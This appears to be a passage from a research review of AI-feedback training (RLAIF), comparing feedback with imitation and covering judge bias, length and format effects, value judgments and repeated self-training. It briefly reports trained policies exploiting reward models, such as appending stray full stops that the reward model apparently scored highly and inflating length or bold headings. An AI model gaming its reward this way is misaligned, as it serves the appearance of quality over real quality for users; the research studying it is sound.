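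Lee and colleagues' dialogue test is the only same-checkpoint experiment on language models described here in which people other than the researchers rated the results. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a more recent study, used human raters to compare image generators. It showed them pairs of images for 100 prompts, one from the original model and one from a version trained on its own rewards without an outside check. Both images in a pair started from the same random noise, and the raters did not know which model had made which. They found the trained model's images less faithful to the prompts.

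## Other explanations for the gains from AI feedback

Human raters can show that a policy improved, but not why. In many AI feedback experiments, the labeler was a much stronger model than the policy, and the developers could instead have trained the policy to imitate answers written by the labeler. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested whether this simpler method works as well in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*.

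### Feedback compared with imitation

They took about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers by GPT-3.5, and had GPT-4 and Claude answer the same requests. This gave them three sets of demonstrations, or answers to imitate. The policies started from pretrained models in the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

Some policies were trained only to imitate the demonstrations for every request. Others imitated the demonstrations for a tenth of the requests and received AI feedback on the rest. (A 7-billion-parameter Llama model had learned little more from the full set of demonstrations than from a tenth of it.) For each remaining request, GPT-4 or Claude compared a demonstration with an answer from the policy, and the policy was then trained on these judgments with DPO.

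The scores came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an evaluator model compares a policy's answers to 805 requests with those of an older GPT-3 model. Sharma and colleagues used the labeler as the evaluator and gave it the same prompt, so the feedback trained the policies on almost exactly what the benchmark measured.

For most base models trained on GPT-3.5's demonstrations, feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate by more than ten points. But training only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better for every base model. The pattern was the same with Claude. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the feedback, the feedback added little or nothing.

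Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback clearly beats imitation only when the base model is strong enough and the labeler is more capable than the model that wrote the demonstrations. On this account, much of the apparent benefit of GPT-4's feedback came from making up for GPT-3.5's weaker demonstrations.

The evidence for the first condition includes a swap. Llama 7B had gained little from feedback, so the researchers trained it on the preference pairs made for Mistral 7B, and the other way round. Llama reached a win rate of 47.6 per cent on Mistral's pairs and 45.0 per cent on its own. Mistral reached 68.5 per cent on Llama's pairs and 71.1 per cent on its own. The base model evidently mattered much more than whose answers the labeler had compared. (If GPT-3.5 supplied the other answer in each pair, as in the main runs, the swap changed only half of the data.)

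They don't extend the conclusion to human feedback. People asked to write thousands of demonstrations may write shorter and worse answers than they would prefer to read, so a policy can learn something from their comparisons that it doesn't learn from their demonstrations. A capable model has less trouble writing good answers. Comparing two answers may even require more computation than writing one, because the model has to read both.

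### Why good labels may not be enough

To explain the result, Sharma and colleagues simulated a toy problem with 100 possible answers of known quality. A strong teacher's answers centred on the 80th percentile and a weak student's on the 40th. One policy imitated 500,000 of the teacher's answers. The other started as the student and learned from 500,000 pairs of the student's answers, with labels based on true quality. Feedback improved the student, but imitating the teacher produced a better policy.

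The labels could not have been better, so the problem was the answers. If the student's answers had a standard deviation of 10 points (a hypothetical figure), only about three in 100,000 would reach the teacher's average. Feedback can't reinforce answers that almost never occur, which is the coverage problem from the theory of sharpening. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect feedback to do better than imitation if the student sometimes writes better answers than the teacher's.

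The simulation fits some of their experiments better than others. In the simulation, the student wrote both answers in each pair, but in the real training one of the two was a demonstration. Few answers in the pairs were as good as GPT-4's when GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations. But when GPT-4 wrote them, half of the answers were GPT-4's own, so a lack of good answers can't fully explain why feedback added so little.

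### When the labeler is no stronger than the policy

If the same checkpoint is both policy and labeler, imitating the labeler's default answers means imitating the policy's own, which should gain nothing. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by training Llama-3.1 8B on its own most likely answers, and its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 62.7. The improvement in Lee and colleagues' same-checkpoint dialogue experiment therefore can't come from imitating a stronger model. In this respect, it is better evidence for the value of a model's judgments than the larger gains from GPT-4's feedback.

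The second condition of Sharma and colleagues does not rule out gains from same-checkpoint feedback, even though the labeler is no more capable than the writer. Their feedback had to compete with demonstrations from a model far better than the policy, while same-checkpoint feedback only has to improve on what the policy already writes. In the toy problem, the student would stay around the 40th percentile if it imitated its own answers, and feedback raised it higher. But that result depended on perfect labels, and the simulation gives no reason to think that a model's own verdicts are accurate enough.

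Even here, imitation remains a serious alternative to AI feedback. The policy could imitate what the same model writes with the constitution in its prompt, or the best of the model's several attempts. Sharma and colleagues did not include this kind of imitation in their comparisons.

### Comparisons with newer models

Geng and colleagues come closest to repeating the comparison with newer models, and their results favour preference training. They started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model already trained on strong demonstrations, including some by GPT-4o. They used DPO to train it to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Its average score over 11 benchmarks, most of which have answer keys or automatic checks, rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it to imitate the answers of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model helped less. Geng and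 colleagues point out that its earlier training may have left it with little to gain from more imitation.

So preference training can still help a policy that has had good demonstrations, at least on these benchmarks. But the experiment always labeled the larger model's answer as the better one, without using an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that AI judges help. When GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs, it agreed with this rule 80.5 per cent of the time, and the resulting policy averaged 62.9, no better than the one trained on the rule's labels. Any consistent contrast between better and worse answers may therefore produce some of the gains that developers credit to a judge.

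Llama-3.1 8B improved slightly with no judge and no answers better than its own. When DPO trained it to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama, its average score rose by 0.4 points. With the labels reversed, the score fell by 0.7. In same-checkpoint feedback, however, both answers come from the same model, so the labeler has to find the better one without relying on model size.

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) makes a comparison closer to self-feedback, using a model that writes its own questions, answers them, and grades the answers against rubrics it also wrote. Having a stronger teacher do the grading changed the results very little. DPO used only the best and worst answers, and the researchers suspect that the model could already tell those apart. Imitating the teacher's highest-scored answers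 worked slightly better than self-feedback, in line with Sharma and colleagues, but using the teacher's answers in DPO made the model worse.

*Opera* (2026) found that fine-tuning a coding agent on its own work, done with the help of a critic's written notes, matched fine-tuning it on a stronger model's work in tests on unfamiliar code repositories. It also better preserved the agent's ability to generalise. Together, the newer results suggest that the best method depends on what the policy has already learned and how the data are used in training. They don't support a general rule that imitation is enough.

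### Evaluators related to the labeler

The AlpacaEval scores have a separate problem because GPT-4 was judging policies that had learned from GPT-4. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun et al., 2025) gives reason to think that this overlap favours imitation more than feedback, although one would expect the opposite because feedback trains a policy on the evaluator's verdicts.

"Preference Leakage" reports an experiment with pairs of students, one trained on data from GPT-4o and the other on data from Gemini 1.5, in which both teachers judged the results. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges. For a Mistral 7B student that had imitated its teacher's answers, the score was 23.6 per cent, roughly equivalent to winning 62 per cent of comparisons under its own teacher and 38 per cent under the other judge.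 When the teachers supplied only preference labels for DPO, the score was 5.2 per cent, equivalent to win rates of about 53 and 47 per cent.

GPT-4 may therefore have overrated the policies that imitated it in Sharma and colleagues' experiments, and some of imitation's advantage may not be real. It is hard to say how much, because the leakage scores come from different models, and the score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two teachers. A low score can also mean that two judges share the same bias. Human ratings of the same policies would settle how much of the advantage is real.

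Much of the leakage comes from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits while keeping their content, the score for one GPT–Gemini pairing fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so self-training results that rely on an answer key are largely unaffected.

### Length and format

Longer answers can win comparisons without being better, and preference training can exaggerate a slight bias toward them. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this kind of exaggeration with bold headings. A small Llama model used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. After DPO training on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it used 81.1. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers instead lowered the average to 4.4, and DPO on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed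 it from the original. A labeler with a slight bias toward length could likewise lead a policy to write answers far longer than any the labeler approved.

In the summarisation experiments of Lee and colleagues, the standard RLAIF policy's summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the model it started from. To correct for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate the preference at equal lengths. For direct RLAIF, this correction lowered the preference for the trained policy from 74 to 65 per cent. Length thus accounts for more than a third, but not all, of that policy's 24-point lead over an even split.

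They warn that the correction is only as accurate as the regression. The correction may also remove too much, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post.

Correcting for length mattered less in dialogue. With the large labeler, it lowered the preference for the trained policy only from 63 to 61 per cent. The same-checkpoint policy was trained on the same task, so length probably doesn't explain most of its gain either, unless direct rewards lengthened its answers much more.

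Format is easier to separate from quality when there is an answer key. Song and colleagues scored maths answers in two ways, either accepting only correct answers in the required format or also accepting correct answers in looser formats. The two scores differed before training but agreed after one round, so the researchers could attribute the part of the accuracy gain that exceeded the generation–verification gap to formatting.

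Raters of open-ended text have no second score to consult. Lee and colleagues noticed that their trained policies often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward model scored such endings highly. They removed these characters before raters saw the summaries, which kept attention on the content but also hid a small flaw that the training had introduced.

### Instruction training and weak demonstrations

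In the same-size summarisation experiment, only the labeler had general instruction training. The policy was trained on demonstration summaries written by Reddit users, which were not especially good. Raters preferred the summaries of the standard RLAIF policy, trained with the large labeler, to the users' summaries 79 per cent of the time.

Sharma and colleagues would expect feedback to look good in circumstances close to these, where the demonstrations are weak and the labeler may write better ones. A policy that imitated the small labeler's summaries might have done as well as one trained on its judgments, but Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison. The same doubt applies to direct RLAIF on summaries, which used the same labeler. In the dialogue experiment, the policy and the labeler had the same instruction training, so a difference in that training can't explain the result.

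### A cleaner test

A test that rules out most of these explanations would start every version from the same checkpoint and give each the same requests and amount of computation. The model would write several answers to each request with the constitution in its prompt, then score them all.

| Version | Training data | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted original | None; it keeps the constitution in its prompt | – |
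| Plain imitation | One of the answers, picked at random | Following the constitution without the prompt |
| Selective imitation | The highest-scored answer | The labeler's judgment |
| Preference training | The highest- and lowest-scored answers | Learning from rejected answers |

The two imitation versions have to be separate because choosing the best answer already uses the labeler's judgment. If preference training only matches selective imitation, the more complicated update is unnecessary, but the labeler's judgments may still be valuable. If selective imitation only matches plain imitation, the labeler's scores have added nothing beyond what a good prompt provides.

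Preference training needs two further controls, one with shuffled labels and one that always prefers the longer answer. The second is needed because a crude rule can match AI labels, as Geng and colleagues' model-size rule matched GPT-4o's. When both answers come from the same model, size can't separate them, and length is the obvious crude rule to test.

Answers should be graded by people who don't know which version wrote them, or against an answer key where there is one. Correcting the scores of a judge model related to the one being tested is only a partial substitute. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student models more often than it wrongly favoured their rivals, and their best correction reduced the difference from 17.8 to 7.3 points. To control for length, Lee and colleagues recommend adding a training penalty that keeps all policies' answers similar in length,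 which avoids relying on a regression afterwards. Any clean-up of formatting should apply to every version.

Their same-checkpoint dialogue experiment is the closest published approximation. Three independent human raters judged each set of answers, but the experiment had no imitation baseline and no control labels. Yuan and colleagues tested a form of selective imitation by training on highly rated answers alone, but their main judge was GPT-4. Adding selective imitation to the dialogue experiment would take one more fine-tuned model and another round of human ratings.

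## Judgments about values and taste

Experimenters can use an answer key to measure the generation–verification gap in arithmetic. There is no answer key for which of two refusals is kinder or which of two poems is better, so they have to rely on somebody's opinion. Saying that a model judges such things better than it writes them therefore means that its preferences match those of some particular group.

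The choice of raters can reverse the result. Suppose half of a policy's replies to people in distress are blunt and half are gentle, and the labeler keeps only the blunt ones. One panel of raters gives blunt replies 0.7 on average and gentle ones 0.5. For this panel, filtering raises average quality from 0.6 to 0.7, a gap of +0.1. For a second panel with the opposite taste, the same filtering produces a gap of −0.1, and neither panel has made a mistake. Instructions to raters can also favour one side, as they did in the harmlessness tests of Constitutional AI.

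When there is no answer key, a model could write one itself, but that is a different task from judging an answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares judging a given answer with specifying all the acceptable ones, and finds that model-written tests reject too many correct alternatives.

No published study appears to have measured the gap itself on value-laden tasks. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps, and note that aesthetic outputs are hard to measure objectively. They measured only the factual gap. Existing studies each test one part of the question: whether a model's verdicts match its own writing, whether they match people's verdicts, or whether training on them works. How much the lack of an answer key matters depends on the subject. Almost everyone would reject the cracking app in the wifi example, far fewer would agree about whether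 sweatshops help poor countries, and readers of poetry expect to disagree.

### Clear-cut harms

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found some early evidence that models have moral knowledge they don't use by default. They asked models whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, when the text gave no clue. The right answer is that one can't tell, so this test does have an answer key. Without further instruction, larger models relied more on stereotypes. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, had an 84 per cent lower bias score when the prompt asked for an unbiased answer and the model first wrote about how to give one. The prompt never defined bias, so the model had to rely on a concept it had already learned.

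The latent value hypothesis predicts something like this. However, the experiment compares two prompts rather than a model's writing with its judging. The models had also been trained with RLHF, and more RLHF lowered the bias score with or without the instruction.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VALCON*, come closer to comparing a model's writing with its judging. They drew up 158 principles about matters such as physical safety, the rule of law and benevolence. For each principle, a model wrote about 100 questions with answers, following a prompt that asked for roughly half of the answers to comply with the principle and half to violate it. They then cleared the context, had the same model label each case as compliant or violating, and counted how often this label matched the one intended when the answer was written.

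Agreement across 24 models ranged from 99.8 per cent for GPT-5.1, with Chinese prompts, to 71.0 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct. The overall figure can be misleading because some models wrote very few violating cases, so Wu and colleagues also report a balanced score that gives violating and non-violating cases equal weight. The last two columns of the table show agreement on each kind of case, calculated from the two scores and the share of violating cases.

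| Model (Chinese prompts) | Share of cases meant to violate | Overall agreement | Agreement on compliant cases | Agreement on violating cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 99.8% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9% | 93.5% | 99% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 10% | 90.2% | over 99% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct | 39% | 71.0% | over 99% | 26% |

In almost all the disagreements within these models, the model tried to write a violating answer but judged it compliant when it reread the answer.

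Wu and colleagues ran a blind audit of 200 disagreements to find out whether the writer or the judge was at fault. In 164 (82 per cent), the text did not fit the label the writer had aimed for. In 30 (15 per cent), the text fit the label and the judge was wrong. The other six were ambiguous, evasive or unresolved.

When the model failed to write what the prompt asked for, it had usually failed to write something bad. Models are heavily trained against that, and the prompt ruled out violence, hate speech, illegal content, privacy violations and politically sensitive material even in the "violating" answers, which made it hard to violate a principle about physical safety. The same model noticed these failures when it read the text afresh, and on one reading this is the gap that self-training needs. But although writing a harmless answer when asked for a harmful one counts as a mistake in this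 benchmark, nobody would want RLAIF to fix it.

The other direction matters more for self-training, because a policy normally tries to comply. The audit included 50 cases in which a model rejected an answer that it had meant to be compliant. The auditors blamed the writing for 23 of these and the judging for 24. A rejection that is right half the time is still useful if bad answers are rare, since it removes far more of them than chance would. The trouble is that the judges rejected so little. Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct confirmed about 99.8 per cent of its compliant cases, so discarding the rest could raise their quality by at most 0.2 percentage points. (A labeler that compared two compliant answers might find more to choose between, but VALCON only asked for a yes-or-no label.)

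High consistency can therefore both help and hurt self-feedback. Reasoning models were the most consistent. The reasoning version of Qwen3-Next-80B agreed with itself 98.9 per cent of the time, although it may differ from the non-reasoning version in more than reasoning.

### Contested moral questions

How well a model judges clear cases is a poor guide to how well it judges hard ones. VALCON includes 15,800 clear-cut cases. The model that wrote each case also gave it the intended label with high confidence. Llama-3-8B-Instruct matched 99.6 per cent of these labels but only 81.4 per cent of the labels on a harder set. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 83.6 and 49.0 per cent.

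Wu and colleagues drew the 710 hard cases from ones on which a model had disagreed with itself. They kept only those on which GPT-5.1, Doubao-Seed and DeepSeek-R1 agreed, and used the shared answer as the label. An error on this set is therefore a disagreement with three models. The filter also discarded every case on which the three disagreed, probably including many of the most contested ones.

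Most models were more lenient than the three. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, matched 98.0 per cent of the compliant labels but only 74.4 per cent of the violating ones. The benchmark can't show whether these mismatches are Gemini 3 Pro's errors or the three models are merely stricter. If the three are right, Gemini 3 Pro would let about a quarter of subtle violations through as a labeler. Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct, which agreed with its own intentions least often, matched 94.2 per cent of the labels here. This is consistent with the view that it had trouble writing violations rather than recognising them.

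Training on the clear cases did little to improve accuracy on the hard ones. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the clear cases, accuracy on the hard set rose by 1.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, but fell by 3.4 points for Llama-3-8B. All three models gained between 0.9 and 2.8 points when training included an additional term that made a model's internal states for its own answers more similar to those for other models' answers. Labels that models easily agree on may only repeat distinctions a policy can already make.

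The wording of an instruction can determine a model's answer to a contested question without anyone noticing. In another experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences about occupations, such as one about a nurse whose shift was ending. When the prompt asked the largest models to avoid gender bias, their use of female pronouns did not correlate with the share of women in each occupation. When the prompt gave them the employment statistics to match, the correlation was close to 1. Ganguli and colleagues leave open which result is fairer.

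"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" reports an experiment in which models were asked whether a law student should be admitted to a course, with only the student's race changed. With no further instruction, the 175-billion-parameter model was 3 per cent less likely to favour admission for Black students than for white ones. When told to ignore race and to reason about how to do so, it was 7 per cent more likely to favour admission for Black students. Some people would call the second result an overcorrection, and others a remedy for past injustice. If a labeler is told to prefer the "fairer" answer and the constitution is no more specific, which of these meanings it applies depends on its priors.

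A labeler's stance on such a question might also depend on how the question is worded. For *VAL-BENCH*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) collected about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia sections on controversies. One prompt in a pair might ask the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary stage of development. A second model scored how closely the positions in the two replies matched, from 0 (complete contradiction) to 100 (complete agreement).

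The scores ranged from 7.4 for a base model to 68.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5. GPT-5-chat scored 19.5, so it usually argued for whichever side the prompt named. Refusing both prompts counts as full agreement, which raises the scores of cautious models. Claude Haiku 3.5 refused both on 15 per cent of pairs, but Claude Sonnet 4 scored almost as high, at 68.3, and refused both on only 2.4 per cent. Reasoning raised the score of a large Qwen3 model from 42.9 to 57.4 but made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's score.

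A low score isn't necessarily a fault, because the prompts asked for an argument and a model that argues either side may be following instructions. The scoring model was also imperfect. People gave an average score of 99 to a sample of replies built to agree, while the scoring model gave similar replies 81.5. Gupta and colleagues tested only essays, but if a model's self-labels shift with the framing as much as its essays do, any slant in the labeling prompt will end up in the policy trained on those labels.

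Having the labeler reason before it chooses may help less here than in mathematics, because shallow checking makes a label look more considered without changing it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined three models' written reasoning about moral questions. More than half of the texts committed to a verdict early, and the checking that followed was often superficial. Nearly 95 per cent of QwQ-32B's texts that contained any checking relied on shallow reconsideration. Claude's texts more often corrected a mistake or tried to make a strong case for the opposing view.

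### Stated values and enacted values

RLAIF assumes that a model can be trained to write according to the values it applies when it judges. This is worth doing only if its writing doesn't already reflect those values, and researchers have looked for such a difference in several studies.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) defines a judgment–action gap, which resembles the gap between labeler and policy. A model first reasons about what a character called Dana should do in a dilemma, then faces the same dilemma itself. The gap is the share of dilemmas in which the model usually breaks a norm after advising Dana to respect it. The model can reason at length about Dana but must reply with a single letter when it acts, so some of the gap could be due to the lack of reasoning before it acts.

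*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 scenarios in which someone asks for ordinary advice. For each one, a model stated whether good advice would encourage, discourage or be neutral toward ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The model then wrote the advice, and two GPT-4.1 models identified the values in it.

An F1 score averaged over the three possible stances measured how well the advice agreed with the stated values, with 1 being perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it wrote the advice directly and 0.42 when it reasoned in four steps first. Random labels would have scored 0.30. On a sample of 500 scenarios, reasoning also lowered the scores of small Llama and Qwen models by about 0.04, but raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 0.02. Values such as power and achievement often appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning but not in its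 advice, while security usually appeared in both.

Correcting the finished advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. An automated checker compared GPT-4o's draft with its stated values, and another model wrote instructions for revising it. One revision raised the score from 0.45 to 0.54, and two raised it to 0.58. Revising only the reasoning barely changed the score. The same kind of checker supplied both the corrections and the final scores, which would inflate the gain. But blind human raters also found that the revised advice matched the stated values better, in 65 to 68 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties.

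This result supports one part of the case for self-feedback, because checks on the finished text found problems that reasoning beforehand had not prevented. But GPT-4o was not checking itself, and advice that agrees more closely with stated values isn't necessarily better. For example, it may be right to leave achievement out of a reply to someone who has lost a job, even if the model listed it as a value to encourage. Training on such checks would make the policy follow its labeler's stated values more closely.

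The way experimenters ask can also create a gap between a model's stated and enacted values. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models in two ways. One ranking came from direct comparisons of values, such as truthfulness against privacy, and the other from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

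When both tests forced a choice, the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the direct comparisons also allowed "equal" and "depends" and the experimenters ignored those answers. Evidently, many of the forced choices reflected preferences that the model barely had. But when the dilemmas allowed these options too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they declined to choose so often that the remaining choices could not support a ranking.

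The standard RLAIF prompt forces the same kind of choice. Soft labels help only a little, since a label of 0.55 could reflect either a slight preference or none. Letting the labeler declare a tie, and dropping the tied pairs, might leave fewer but better labels. Mahajan and colleagues did not train on the answers, so this is untested.

They did try giving each model its own stated ranking in the system prompt while it worked through the dilemmas. This often made the agreement worse, and it did so consistently for Claude models. A labeler with a long constitution might have similar trouble applying it. (Bai and colleagues gave theirs one principle at a time, which may have spared them the problem.)

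### Taste

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models share people's taste in writing. They had 20 models write poems, stories, speeches, advertisements and other pieces, then removed any pieces with factual or grammatical errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. For each pair, at least two of three annotators had to prefer the same text, and the two texts' scores had to differ by at least one point.

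Fourteen general-purpose models, asked to pick the better of two texts, agreed with the annotators 53.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Seven reward models averaged 58.2 per cent.

The averages hide large differences. Doubao-1.5-Pro matched the annotators on 68.7 per cent of the 1,200 English pairs, while OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting, matched them on only 42.0 per cent of the 600 Chinese pairs. Choosing at random would give a score of about 50 per cent and would very rarely produce either result, so o3 probably had consistent preferences that differed from the annotators'. In English scriptwriting, 13 of the 14 models scored below 50 per cent. That category seems to contain only about 23 pairs, but the result suggests that models may share preferences that these readers did not have.

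Collecting more labels from such judges would not correct for a taste that they share.

A judge's accuracy on such pairs translates into a small gain in quality. If two drafts differ by one point on the four-point scale, a judge that picks the better one with probability a beats a random choice by

(a − 0.5) points on average.

This is 0.04 points at 53.9 per cent and 0.19 points at 68.7 per cent. A policy choosing among its own drafts would probably gain less, because its drafts tend to be more alike than texts by different models.

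Reasoning made no consistent difference among the general-purpose models, but training did seem to matter. The best reward model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason before it scores, reached 81.8 per cent in English, well above every larger general-purpose model. (Ying and colleagues give this figure in their abstract as the accuracy of reasoning reward models in general, but the three they tested averaged about 65 per cent over both languages.) So the annotators' taste was to some extent learnable, even though most models didn't apply it when asked. No judge could be expected to reach 100 per cent, since one of the three annotators may have disagreed with the label.

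WritingPreferenceBench tests only how well models judge writing. It doesn't show whether any model judges better than it writes, because it doesn't compare the quality of a model's average draft with the quality of the draft the model would choose.

### Training on a model's own labels

The best evidence that models can supply their own labels for helpfulness and harmlessness comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). They started with pretrained models, which frequently did no better than guessing when they judged one example at a time, even with a carefully optimised prompt. Wen and colleagues instead looked for a whole set of labels that made sense together, a method they call internal coherence maximization.

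Each item in the data is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and its label is true or false. The method gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability the model gives to the label yᵢ of example xᵢ after seeing the other labeled examples. The sum is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest, which tends to happen when a single idea underlies them. With four examples, predicting every label at 0.9 gives a sum of −0.42, while predicting every label at 0.6 gives −2.04. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labels that rank A above B and also B above A. Without this penalty, a set with every example labeled "true" could score very well. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

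Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the model's most likely label given the others, and repairs any contradictions this causes. The new label stays if the score goes up. If the score goes down, the label may still stay, but this is less likely after a larger drop or later in the search. The method can also revisit earlier labels, so a bad start need not ruin the result. Finally, the experimenters fine-tune the model on the final set of labels.

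On maths solutions and common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on the correct labels. On Alpaca, a set of paired responses to users' requests, it worked better than training on human labels. However, the human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test used the majority view of four. This favours a method that picks up the typical opinion over one that learns from individual annotators' quirks and mistakes. The model therefore beat single annotators at predicting a majority view, which may be what a developer wants, but this doesn't show that it understood helpfulness better than people do.

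When asked which of two blog posts was written by a man, people were right 60 per cent of the time, and a model trained on its own labels was right 80 per cent of the time. These answers could be checked because the bloggers had stated their gender. On a question of taste or morals, no such fact could show that the model was right and the people wrong.

Wen and colleagues also tried a variant of the method on a frontier model. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet judged which output in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with a reward model built on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

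The labeler and the policy both derived from Claude 4 Sonnet, so this comes close to same-checkpoint feedback on values. The result is striking, but the scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, the one for Claude 4 Opus. They therefore measure how well the assistant met the company's own standards, as captured by a related model, and independent users might rank the two assistants differently. The comparison is also between sources of labels, so it doesn't show whether the assistant went beyond what its labeler could have written with a good prompt.

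The method failed completely on a test designed to defeat it. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and its labels matched the hidden rule no more often than chance. Consistency could not have revealed the rule, because nothing in the pretraining text links the quality of a poem to the sun. One sentence in the prompt stating the rule would probably have been enough for the model to label the pairs correctly.

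Later theoretical work explains both the successes and the failure. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. It calls the search for coherent labels unsupervised but the whole pipeline semi-supervised, because the search builds on a pretrained model. Labels for value judgments will therefore tend to follow the standard that pretraining made easiest to predict. For everyday helpfulness, that standard was close to the majority view of the annotators. The labels are likely to miss the preferences of a reader with unusual taste, or of a community whose norms seldom appear in the training text, much as they missed the preference for poems about the sun.

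## Repeated self-training and what outside information changes

If one round of self-training improves a policy, developers can repeat it with the improved policy as the new labeler. The hypothetical labeler from the worked example accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, so each round of filtering doubles the odds that an answer is right. If those rates held, accuracy would rise from 40 per cent to 57, 73 and then 84 per cent over the first three rounds, and would exceed 99.8 per cent after ten, even if no one supplied any correct answers.

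### Why the gains stop

Song and colleagues tested repeated self-training on grade-school maths, using four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, a model wrote answers and gave a reasoned yes-or-no verdict on each one, and they trained it on the results. The generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast for the largest model as for the smallest. On harder competition problems, the drop took about four rounds.

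The scoring method mattered more than model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model scored answers by the probability it gave to "Correct", the gap nearly vanished after one round. This scoring tends to make the answers to a question all right or all wrong in a single round, which leaves little variation for the next.

The arithmetic is wrong because it assumes the labeler makes new mistakes in every round. In the worked example, the labeler accepted 56 of 100 answers, and 24 of those were wrong. If it reads the 56 again and reaches the same verdicts, it accepts them all. The gap is then zero, and accuracy stays at 57 per cent.

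A model's verdicts on the same answer seem to be stable. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times each, and the larger models gave nearly the same verdict every time on most answers. In practice, a second round of self-training still gains something, because the policy writes new answers and the labeler has changed a little. But the new wrong answers tend to resemble the old ones that the labeler accepted, since training reinforced those mistakes.

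Repeated training also reduces the variety of a policy's answers, which is often measured by pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k answers is right. Over the rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. The policy became more reliable on some questions but no longer found the right answer to others, even in many attempts.

A hypothetical test with two questions shows how both can happen at once. On question A, half of the policy's answers are right, and the labeler accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones. On question B, only 5 per cent are right, and the labeler accepts wrong answers twice as often as right ones because it mistakes a common error for the right answer. The table keeps these acceptance rates constant for simplicity.

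| Rounds | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 27.5% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 2.6% | 34.6% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.3% | 40.6% | 78% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.7% | 44.8% | 67% |

The right answer to B is becoming so rare that later training would struggle to find and reinforce it, even with a perfect labeler. Average accuracy doesn't show this problem because it keeps rising steadily.

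Song and colleagues tested whether the labeler's mistakes cause the loss of variety by rerunning the 7-billion-parameter model's training with an answer key in place of its own verdicts. Pass@k no longer fell for large k. This was one model on one set of problems, but it is fairly direct evidence that the loss comes from training on wrong answers the model accepted, not from repeated training itself.

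### Prolonged training on a model's own consensus

Each of those two or three rounds was large, whereas Shafayat and colleagues updated the labels after every small step. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math, a maths model with 7 billion parameters, wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common final answer to its problem and 0 if it didn't. The researchers then made one small update to the model and repeated the process.

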